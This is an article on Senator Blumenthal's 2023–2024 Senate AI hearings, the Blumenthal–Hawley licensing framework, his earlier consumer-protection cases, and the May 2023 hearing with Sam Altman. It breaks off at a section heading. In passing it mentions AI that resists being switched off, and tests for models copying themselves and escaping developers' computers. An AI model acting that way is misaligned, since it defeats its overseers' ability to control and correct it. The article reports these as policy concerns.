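# Richard Blumenthal's Senate AI hearings and his licensing framework for advanced AI

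## What the subcommittee was and what a hearing can do

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired six United States Senate hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) between May 2023 and September 2024. He worked with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. In September 2023, a few days before the third hearing, they published a one-page framework for a federal AI law, which was a statement of principles, not a bill. Its best-known proposal would require companies developing advanced AI to get a license from a new, independent federal regulator.

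The two men belong to opposite wings of American politics, but they had much in common on technology companies. Both had been state attorneys general, who enforce state law and often sue companies on behalf of consumers. Both also believed that Congress had left social media alone for too long. At the first hearing, Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Hawley was harsher at the third hearing, where he described the results of leaving social media to large corporations as "nearly an unmitigated disaster" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025).

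### The subcommittee

The Senate does most of its detailed work in committees, which delegate some of it to subcommittees. Blumenthal held his hearings in the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In 2023, the subcommittee had eleven of the Senate's 100 members, six Democrats and five Republicans.

The subcommittee began with a much narrower purpose. Neely (2011), in *Franken to head new subcommittee on online privacy*, reported that Senator Al Franken of Minnesota would lead a new panel overseeing online privacy law, and expected it to spend much of its time on how companies such as Facebook and Google used personal information. A 2013 statement of jurisdiction on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Privacy, Technology and the Law* page lists five areas of responsibility, all concerning privacy. The last is the "privacy implications of new or emerging technologies".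 The subcommittee later lapsed. Senator Dick Durbin re-established it when he became chair of the full committee, according to his office's *Durbin, Grassley Announce Subcommittees and Subcommittee Chairs and Ranking Members* (2021).

By 2024 the description of the subcommittee's jurisdiction had broadened. In *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Senator Blumenthal's office said the subcommittee covered legal issues concerning technology and social media platforms, including civil rights and "the impacts of new or emerging technologies", without limiting it to privacy. A press release is not a formal rule of jurisdiction, but this one helps explain how a panel set up to look at online advertising and social networks came to hear evidence about engineered viruses and machines that resist being switched off.

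In 2023 and 2024 Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its ranking member, the leading member from the minority party. The chair decides when the subcommittee meets and on what subject. Chairs come from the majority party, so Blumenthal lost the position when Democratic control of the Senate ended in January 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of assignments for the new Congress, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, is chair and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is ranking member. Blumenthal and Hawley remained as ordinary members.

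### Early 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Fortune (2023) described an open letter, written in response to GPT-4, that called for a six-month pause to give society more time to consider the risks. Hawley said in May that the subcommittee could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

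No federal statute at that time set general safety rules for the companies building these models, but existing laws still applied to how AI was used. A bank that used AI to decide on loans had to obey lending laws, and a company that used a chatbot to deceive customers was subject to the laws against deception. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, testified at the third hearing that existing rules already governed many uses of AI in the sectors where it was applied. Blumenthal thought these rules were not enough. He argued that having laws on airline and drug safety does not remove the need for separate rules on cars and medical devices.

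In *Senate subcommittee takes yet another look at AI regulation*, Nelson (2023) counted two frameworks, one comprehensive regulatory bill and several narrower bills in Congress by mid-September 2023, and noted that European regulators were well ahead.

Meanwhile, on 21 July 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included letting inside and outside experts test the companies' models before release, and developing ways to mark AI-generated sound and pictures. Nvidia endorsed the commitments on 12 September, the day Dally testified.

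Blumenthal responded to the commitments at his second hearing, four days after they were announced. According to the transcript his office published, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he thanked the president, then called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and complained that on some of the most serious issues the companies had promised only to pay attention to the problem. He also argued that if companies could agree to security testing and transparency voluntarily, those goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. His criticism about enforcement was largely right. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but the commitments did not assign any agency to check whether the companies kept them, and they set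 no penalty.

### The six hearings

The table below is based on the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed records for May and September 2023 and its web pages for *Principles for Regulation* (2023), *The Future of Journalism* (2024), *Election Deepfakes* (2024) and *Insiders' Perspectives* (2024). Each full title begins with "Oversight of A.I." or "Oversight of AI". Blumenthal presided at all six hearings.

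| Date | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI); Christina Montgomery (IBM); Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for Regulation | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley); Yoshua Bengio (Mila and Université de Montréal); Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia); Brad Smith (Microsoft); Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
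| 10 January 2024 | The Future of Journalism | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast); Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters); Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance); Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York) |
| 16 April 2024 | Election Deepfakes | Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia); Ben Colman (Reality Defender); Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI); David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state) |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University); Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google); William Saunders (formerly OpenAI); David Evan Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy) |

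The hearings covered a wide range of subjects. Two of the six dealt with journalism and with faked recordings of political candidates, subjects far removed from catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. The Judiciary Committee also held hearings on AI outside this subcommittee. According to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the July hearing was the committee's fifth on AI that year but only the second in this subcommittee.

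### From a hearing to a law

At a hearing, witnesses swear an oath, read a statement and answer senators' questions. Senators may send further questions afterwards, and the committee eventually prints the answers along with any documents members have put into the record. For the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal submitted ten items, including a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that takes up more than 1,200 pages. The printed volume came out the following year.

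A witness who knowingly lies under oath about a material fact commits a crime. But a chief executive who promises senators that the company would welcome regulation does not place the company, or the senators who applaud, under any legal duty.

Unlike testimony, the framework set down what two senators wanted, but it had no more legal force. Blumenthal called it a blueprint. Before anyone could vote on a licensing system, somebody had to draft legislation specifying which companies need a licence, on what grounds the regulator may refuse one, what the penalties are, and who pays for the staff. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year.

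After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to a committee based on the bill's subject, so a senator who has held hearings on a topic may see the resulting bill go to a different committee, such as Commerce. The committee can amend the bill and vote to send it to the full Senate, or take no action, which is what happens to most bills. Hearings are much more common than bills that leave committee. Between 2021 and 2024, by the Senate Judiciary Committee's own count, the committee and its subcommittees held 233 hearings and reported 56 bills. That ratio is only a rough guide, because many of the hearings concerned nominees or general oversight and were never meant to produce legislation.

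The next obstacle is the Senate floor, where the majority leader largely controls which bills get time. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate and then a simple majority to pass. Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so even if united they would have needed nine Republicans to end debate. This is one reason Hawley's support for the framework mattered. After the Senate, the House of Representatives must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

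AI bills had trouble reaching the floor. At the April 2024 hearing, Hawley criticised the Senate's leaders for failing to bring AI legislation to a vote, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024). TechTarget reported in *Lawmakers concerned about deepfake AI's election impact* that none of the bills on AI and deepfakes had advanced to the floor of either chamber. Durbin had warned at the first hearing that the Senate was created to slow things down and that Congress was not designed to deal with rapid technological change.

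Blumenthal argued that a coalition needs information and that hearings spread it among colleagues who would later have to vote. The attendance lists suggest that this was slow work. Thirteen senators came to the May 2023 hearing, including four from outside the subcommittee, and seven came to the one in September. Press coverage and the printed record presumably reached others. Blumenthal also hoped the hearings would prompt the industry to act without legislation. He said in May that it did not have to wait for Congress and could take the voluntary steps that many social media companies had not.

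### Licences, registration and lawsuits

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a licence and a registration. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires evidence that the drug is safe and effective and can refuse approval or withdraw it later. A person who registers an ordinary business with a state files a form with a name and an address, and the state does not judge whether the business is a good idea. Licensing AI developers would resemble drug approval, while registration would only give the government a record of who is building what.

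Testing and auditing fit the same comparison. A clinical trial tests the drug itself, and an AI test examines the model, for instance by checking whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An audit is closer to an inspection of the drug company, in which an outsider checks records and practices against a standard. Altman's description of audits in May 2023 overlapped somewhat with testing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the first U.S. Senate hearing on the "Oversight of A.I."* (2023), he described independent audits as experts reporting whether a model complies with stated safety thresholds, which also involves testing the model.

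A law could require a company to test or audit its model and publish the results, but still let the company decide whether to release it. Under a licensing law, a regulator could refuse permission because of a bad result. The framework's wording is loose on this point. Inside Privacy quotes it as requiring developers of sophisticated general-purpose models "to register", under a heading that proposes a licensing regime.

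Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted the courts to play a part. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a defamatory message on a social network, the injured person can generally sue the user but not the network. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer, because the company's own system composes it in response to a user's request. Altman told the May hearing that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for his company's products, and the two senators introduced a bill to deny AI companies this protection.

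A private right of action lets injured people sue a company themselves. Without one, enforcement may depend on a federal agency or a state attorney general, who may lack the staff or the will to bring the case. Blumenthal told the September 2023 hearing that he and Hawley, as former attorneys general, had a "deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement powers of state officials, but he also wanted private suits and federal enforcement.

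## Blumenthal's record on tobacco, Microsoft and social media

Blumenthal was attorney general of Connecticut from 1991 until he joined the Senate in January 2011. In that post he could sue companies, subpoena their records, and negotiate changes they would make to avoid a lawsuit, but he could not keep a product off the market until its maker had proved it safe. Connecticut is a small state, and in his best-known cases he worked with other attorneys general.

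### Tobacco

In 1996 Blumenthal sued the tobacco companies to recover what Connecticut had spent treating sick smokers. Individual smokers had sued for decades and mostly lost, often because jurors thought they had chosen to smoke. That defence was weaker against a state, which had paid the medical bills without making that choice.

Eight attorneys general reached a national settlement with the tobacco companies in November 1998, and the other states still involved endorsed it within days. Scarponi (1998), in *State Joins National Tobacco Pact; Connecticut To Get $3.5 Billion*, put the total at $206 billion and expected Connecticut's share to grow with inflation to $5.5 billion over 25 years. The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and buses and stop targeting teenagers. Blumenthal said carrying on alone would have taken Connecticut at least five more years. Individuals kept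 their right to sue, which a failed June 1997 agreement would have taken away.

Connecticut had received about $3.1 billion from the tobacco settlement by April 2023, according to *Attorney General Tong Announces Receipt of $124.6 Million Through Tobacco Master Settlement* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2023). Payments continue for as long as the participating companies sell cigarettes. Ten years after the settlement, Blumenthal called the tobacco case "my greatest achievement", in a remark quoted by the Yankee Institute (2009), a Connecticut think tank. He added that his biggest disappointment was having no say in how the state spent the money. He had wanted it to pay for health care and programmes to help people stop smoking, but the governor and legislature could spend it on anything.

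The states could also enforce the settlement in court. In 2005 Blumenthal and the attorneys general of eight other states sued R. J. Reynolds for advertising its Eclipse cigarettes as less dangerous than other brands. They said the advertisements were deceptive and violated the 1998 settlement. A Vermont judge found the advertisements deceptive because the company lacked scientific evidence for the claim, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Applauds Court Decision Finding RJR Deceived Consumers About Health Risks* (2010).

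### Microsoft

On 18 May 1998 the Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft under antitrust law, accusing it of illegally protecting a monopoly. Most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, and the governments said the company used Windows to force its web browser, Internet Explorer, on computer makers and their customers. Internet Explorer competed with a popular browser made by Netscape, a much smaller company.

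At the Department of Justice's *Press Conference "Microsoft"* (1998), Joel Klein, head of the department's antitrust division, read out statements written by Microsoft executives. One thought it would be "very hard" to win browser users on merit alone and more important to "leverage Windows". Blumenthal told Bill Gates to stop his "800-pound gorilla" from blocking the way to the internet. He also warned that a company able to control internet commerce could eventually control commerce itself.

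The trial court found that Microsoft had broken the law and ordered it split into two companies. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, but cancelled the break-up. The Justice Department and nine states then settled. Jay Himes defended the settlement before the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of New York, one of the nine (*Testimony of Mr. Jay Himes*, 2001). He pointed to a three-person technical committee that would work inside Microsoft for five years, at the company's expense, with power to interview staff and read source code. Connecticut and eight other states refused to sign. Blumenthal said the deal had "too many gaps and ambiguities", Fox News reported.

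The states gained rather little by holding out. In November 2002, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly upheld nearly all of the settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Clear Win for Software Giant* described the result as a clear victory for Microsoft. The states did obtain a compliance committee of outside directors, with an officer who would report violations to the attorneys general, and the judge kept the case under her supervision. According to CRN's *States*, Blumenthal called the decision historic because the states had for the first time achieved more than the federal government in a joint antitrust suit. Later that month, the Southeast Missourian reported, he gave up on further appeals and said that consumers were now best served by "turning our focus to enforcement".

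Blumenthal later described the case more favorably. In 2018, on the twentieth anniversary of the lawsuit, he and Tim Wu, a law professor and antitrust scholar, wrote that the government had won and that the world had come to rely on apps and companies created after Microsoft's control was broken. The finding that Microsoft broke the law stood, but the remedies were mostly ones Microsoft had already accepted, and it is hard to know how much of the later competition the lawsuit caused.

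### MySpace and Craigslist

In the mid-2000s many attorneys general worried that adults were using MySpace, then a leading social network, to approach children for sex. Blumenthal and Roy Cooper of North Carolina led a group of states in nearly two years of talks with the company. The states had been threatening to sue, according to NetFamilyNews' *MySpace & 49 attorneys general* (2008). On 14 January 2008 MySpace signed an agreement with 49 states and the District of Columbia.

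The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008) reprints MySpace's agreement with state attorneys general. MySpace agreed to work on making the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default, and to tell users who complained about inappropriate content what it had done within 72 hours of the complaint. An independent examiner, paid by MySpace and approved by the attorneys general, was to check the company's handling of complaints for two years. Facebook and state attorneys general (2008) signed a separate agreement that May.

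MySpace also promised to organise a task force on checking users' ages online. That problem is still unresolved, and the version of the Kids Online Safety Act that a Senate committee approved in August 2026 would require another federal study of it, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

Blumenthal was in a weaker legal position with Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Its "erotic services" section carried advertisements for prostitution, but users wrote them, so Section 230 protected the site from most liability. Jerry Brown, California's attorney general, acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *States want erotic ads off Craigslist* that the law gives internet providers "a lot of protection". Blumenthal negotiated instead, and 43 states announced an agreement with the company on 6 November 2008, according to the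 Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Baker Announces Agreement With CraigsList To Protect Children* (2008). Under the terms in a *Joint Statement* by Craigslist, state attorneys general and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), advertisers in the section would have to give a working telephone number and pay by credit card, and the police could subpoena the card details.

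Eighteen months later Blumenthal subpoenaed Craigslist to find out whether it was doing enough. The Register (2010) cited an outside estimate that the site's revenue from adult advertisements would triple that year, to about $36.3 million. In August 2010 he and 17 other attorneys general demanded that the company close its adult section. Craigslist had pledged in 2008 to police itself better, but the Connecticut Attorney General's Office complained in *Attorney General, Joined By 17 Other States, Calls On Craigslist* (2010) that it was still a "hot spot" for prostitution. Craigslist closed the section in the United States in September and, according to CBS News' *Craigslist Removes Global Sex Listings*, abroad by December.

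Techdirt's *Craigslist Shuts Down Adult Services; Says It's Being Censored* (2010) argued that the attorneys general had no legal basis for pressuring Craigslist, that they wanted headlines, and that the advertisements were already moving to other sites. Blumenthal was running for the Senate at the time. Techdirt had a good point about other sites, since within weeks Blumenthal was leading 21 states in making the same demand of a rival, Backpage, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Leads 21 States In Calling On Backpage* (2010). As a senator, he co-sponsored the Senate bill behind a 2018 law that removed part of Section 230's legal protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking.

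### Facebook's research and the Kids Online Safety Act

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research from Facebook (now Meta). According to one slide, the company's Instagram app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems and was based on self-reports. Those are fair reasons for caution about cause and effect, but they do not explain why the company had kept the findings private.

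Blumenthal then chaired the consumer protection subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, with Marsha Blackburn as ranking member. On 30 September he questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety. His staff had set up an Instagram account for a fictional 13-year-old girl interested in dieting, and Instagram soon recommended accounts that promoted eating disorders. On 5 October the subcommittee heard Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who had copied the documents. She testified that the company put profit ahead of safety, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied. She also called for a specialised federal regulator that people who had worked inside the companies could join. Blumenthal compared her documents with the tobacco industry files he had seen as attorney general.

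He and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. It would let children and parents switch off features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. Its most disputed part is a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable care in designing features so as to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour.

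The Senate passed KOSA on 30 July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, in a package with a children's privacy bill. The House never voted on it, and the bill died at the end of that Congress. Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced it in 2025.

In 2026 the House produced its own version, which replaced the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have reasonable policies and procedures for dealing with the listed harms. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026), but the House passed it on 29 June by 266 votes to 117. Under the Senate bill, a regulator could argue in court that a company had designed a feature carelessly, while under the House bill the argument would be about whether the company had a reasonable policy and enforced it.

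The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA without opposition on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). On 30 September Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general then urged Congress to pass the Senate version. By the end of November the bill still had not reached the floor for a full vote (Connecticut Public, *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). Blumenthal hoped to attach it to another bill before the year ended. Otherwise he expected a better chance in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although Blackburn will by then be leaving to become governor of Tennessee.

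The states again moved faster than Congress. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with most of them that includes limits on how minors use its platforms. The settlement is worth up to about $17 billion and still needs court approval. Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother who has campaigned for online safety rules since her 11-year-old daughter died in 2021, welcomed it but still wanted a federal law covering every company. She said in Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) that companies do not make such changes "unless they're forced to do it".

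### Speech and encryption

Civil-liberties groups have opposed much of this legislation. Their main argument against KOSA is that a company facing liability for contributing to harms such as depression will remove or hide anything risky without weighing each post carefully. They say this would include lawful material that helps teenagers, such as advice on sexuality or on recovering from an eating disorder. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Paul made a similar argument when he blocked the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes both the Senate and House versions on First Amendment grounds. Ed Markey, a Democrat who voted for KOSA in committee, still fears that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people.

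Blumenthal has answered that KOSA regulates how companies design their products and leaves users free to post and search for what they like. In February 2024 he and Blackburn revised the bill to tie the duty of care more closely to design features. They also left enforcement of that duty to the Federal Trade Commission alone, so that state attorneys general could not use it against material they disliked. Several LGBTQ+ organisations then dropped their opposition. In December 2024 the two senators added wording against enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech, and Elon Musk endorsed the bill. These changes reduced the risk to speech but did not remove it, because many of the features at issue, especially recommendations, work by choosing which speech a user sees, so a rule about their design will also affect speech.

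The bill also states that it does not require platforms to verify ages. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some companies may do so anyway to find out which users are minors. Adults might then have to identify themselves to use ordinary websites.

The dispute over encryption concerns another bill, the EARN IT Act, which Blumenthal introduced with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, in 2020. It would remove Section 230 protection from services in cases involving child sexual abuse material. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it cannot search it for such material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others argued that the threat of lawsuits would push companies to weaken or abandon encryption. Blumenthal replied that the bill was not about encryption. The Judiciary Committee amended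 it in 2020 so that offering encryption would not by itself make a company liable, but the 2022 version still let courts consider encryption as evidence, and critics remained concerned. The full Senate has never voted on the bill.

### The recurring tools

Lawsuits are part of Blumenthal's record on all three issues, and he has wanted as many people as possible to be able to bring them. In 1998 he accepted a tobacco settlement that left smokers free to sue. In 2026 he introduced a bill to let families sue technology companies over harm to their children even if they had agreed to private arbitration, which normally keeps a dispute out of court.

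He has also relied heavily on what companies wrote in private. eWeek reported his comment that the evidence in the Microsoft trial "opens a window on a world that consumers rarely, if ever, see". That evidence was available because a court can compel a company to produce its files. Facebook's files came from an employee who copied them, which helps explain why Blumenthal later invited former insiders from AI companies to testify.

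Disclosure duties are a more regular way to get the same information. When he announced the Craigslist agreement, Blumenthal called information "a powerful disincentive and disinfectant," according to MediaPost's *Craigslist, AGs Aim To Curb Prostitution Ads*. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Seeks Details Of Craigslist Effort* (2009) shows that he asked the company the next year to explain how it screened advertisements. The MySpace examiner went further, because an outsider would check the company's account of itself.

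Blumenthal's distrust of voluntary pledges developed later than his other habits. The MySpace and Craigslist agreements relied on cooperation, and in 2008 he presented the Craigslist agreement as a success. By 2010 he was demanding that Craigslist close the section it had promised to clean up. In July 2023, having seen that promise fail, he dismissed the AI companies' commitments to the White House as unenforceable. The framework that he and Hawley published that September includes a counterpart to each of these tools.

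His own link between this history and AI was Congress's failure on social media, which he raised at the first AI hearing.

### What the record lacked

None of these cases required a company to get permission before selling a product. Blumenthal came closest to proposing this in 1998, when, Scarponi reported, he called on Congress to let the FDA regulate tobacco as a drug. Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in 2009, under separate rules, and makers of new tobacco products now generally need its approval to sell them. Blumenthal had argued for a stronger regulator long before he turned to AI, but he had never run a licensing system or written one into law. KOSA does not contain one either. The bill would let platforms launch any feature, and the government would act afterwards if the design was careless.

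The cases also began with harm that had already happened. Smokers had fallen ill, and traffickers had advertised children for sex. The Microsoft case was a partial exception, because Blumenthal and his colleagues also worried about who would control the internet in future. The court was unwilling to do much about that concern. After the 2002 ruling, California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, said the states had asked the judge to look ahead to new areas of Microsoft's dominance, and she had in effect told them to file a new lawsuit.

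These methods would be much harder to apply to an AI-assisted biological attack. There might be no earlier victims to bring lawsuits and no internal study of past harm for an insider to leak. Damages could also come too late or exceed what the company could pay. Blumenthal's consumer protection record therefore explains much of his interest in lawsuits and disclosure for AI, but much less of his support for licensing.

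## The May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman

The subcommittee's first AI hearing, on 16 May 2023, began with a recording of a voice that sounded like Blumenthal's, complaining about the exploitation of personal data, the spread of disinformation and discrimination by algorithms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal then explained that software trained on his Senate speeches had cloned his voice, and that ChatGPT had written the remarks when asked how he would open the hearing.

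He had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and it replied that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. He warned that the same tools could have made him appear to support Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. The demonstration was about impersonation, which existing software could already do, and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

In the rest of his opening statement, Blumenthal said companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He suggested scorecards and "nutrition labels" to encourage companies to compete on safety. He also suggested limiting or banning the most dangerous uses and making companies liable for harm they cause. These ideas were close to his decades of consumer protection work. He did not mention licences. Altman raised licensing in his opening statement soon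 afterwards, and Lindsey Graham pressed for it harder than any other senator.

### What the three witnesses proposed

Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But the three witnesses wanted different kinds of regulation.

| | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Gary Marcus (New York University) | Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
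| What the rules would cover | Models above a threshold of capability | AI products released to very large numbers of people | Particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones |
| Before release | A licence and specific safety tests | A safety review like the FDA's | Impact assessments for high-risk uses |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Review by independent scientists, and an agency able to recall products | Existing regulators |
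| New federal agency | Yes | Yes, at cabinet level | Not needed |
| International action | Standards led by the United States | A neutral international body | No new body proposed |

Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before anyone deploys it. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He also wanted independent audits, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

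Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power used to build a model. He said the threshold would have to change as better algorithms produced the same abilities with less computing power. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, though he admitted this was harder. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

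The choice of threshold affects when a regulator can act. Before training a model, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can only confirm what the model can do by testing it afterwards. Altman's opening statement suggested licensing both the development and release of powerful models. A threshold based only on capability would work for release, but a regulator deciding whether to allow development would have to rely on the planned computing power or some other advance estimate. Persuasion would also be hard to use as a threshold, since almost any chatbot can change somebody's mind about something.

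Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that requiring labels on AI-generated images did not need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licensing because of where the technology was heading rather than what models could do at the time. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. He thought AGI might take a long time to develop.

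Graham compared AI with nuclear power. He said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls who may build one and how. He wanted an AI agency that could issue and withdraw licences, since the threat of going out of business would encourage companies to behave. Altman agreed, and later called the nuclear comparison "a great analogy".

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies, looked to drug regulation instead. He wanted developers to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists to review it. His main concern was release on a huge scale. He thought a company might offer a product to a million or ten million people and fix the problems it found, but should not offer it to a hundred million without any outside review. He also wanted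 an agency to monitor products after release and recall dangerous ones, and public funding for research into more trustworthy AI.

One of Marcus's examples showed a weakness in testing a model by itself. OpenAI had released plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other services, and within weeks outside developers had built AutoGPT, a program that could use the internet and write code with less human direction. Marcus worried about the security risks. A regulator that had tested only the underlying model might have missed them, because some came from what other people later connected to it.

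Marcus also warned that accuracy is hard to measure, which is a problem for both safety tests and Blumenthal's proposed nutrition labels. If a model's training data contains material similar to the test, the model may score well because it has memorised the answers, and its score may be a poor guide to how it will handle something new. Outside scientists therefore need to know what the company trained the model on, which OpenAI had not told them for GPT-4.

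On international regulation, Marcus suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. He argued that companies would benefit too, because training a separate model for each country's rules would be extremely expensive. He admitted that the diplomacy was outside his expertise. Altman supported the general idea and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought America's influence over the supply of advanced chips could help it persuade other countries to accept common standards.

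Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with the other two witnesses about what to regulate. She wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, and thought the European Union's planned AI Act was broadly consistent with this. She said the law should define the high-risk uses and set stricter rules for them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. She opposed waiting for a new agency because existing regulators could already act against some harms, such as discrimination in hiring or lending.

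Montgomery's approach works best when a company knows what its system is for. Hirono objected that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on use would separate the two. Montgomery did not really solve this problem. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, which usually have a definite purpose for it, so rules for particular uses suited its business better than they suited ChatGPT.

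Graham was impatient with her. She told him she did not think a new agency was necessary, and that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. She said she could, but then talked about giving the government the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

### Blumenthal and catastrophic risk

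Blumenthal had said in his opening statement that his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work. When he questioned Altman, he quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and asked whether Altman shared his concern and what Altman's own biggest nightmare was.

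Job loss is a strange reading of a sentence about whether humanity will continue to exist, but Altman did not correct it. He talked about employment, describing GPT-4 as a tool that was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. He expected it to eliminate some jobs entirely, but thought better ones would replace them.

Marcus noticed the omission. After giving his own view on jobs, he said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He was still vague and did not mention extinction or loss of control. Blumenthal thanked him and moved on without asking what kind of harm he meant.

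Kennedy later raised the subject more bluntly, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. His question was partly a joke, but the witnesses answered it more specifically than they had answered Blumenthal's. Altman linked his proposed tests for dangerous capabilities directly to Kennedy's scenario.

Towards the end, Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon AI might become self-aware or able to improve itself. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, and that substantial self-improvement might arrive in two years or in twenty. Altman then said the hearing had rightly spent most of its time on current risks, but that senators should also discuss how to handle more capable systems. Blumenthal agreed that the dangers of such systems might be closer than many people appreciated. He took catastrophic risk seriously when a witness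 raised it, but his own questions that day were mainly about jobs, accuracy, privacy and competition.

Blumenthal also firmly opposed stopping development. He said that foreign adversaries would keep working and that a "flat stop sign" would amount to sticking one's head in the sand. Hawley had asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Marcus had signed it, but said he supported it "spiritually, not literally" and mainly wanted companies to hold back mass releases until they had good safety cases. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he preferred safety standards to a fixed pause, arguing that nobody would know what to do when the six months ended.

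### The warning about weak agencies

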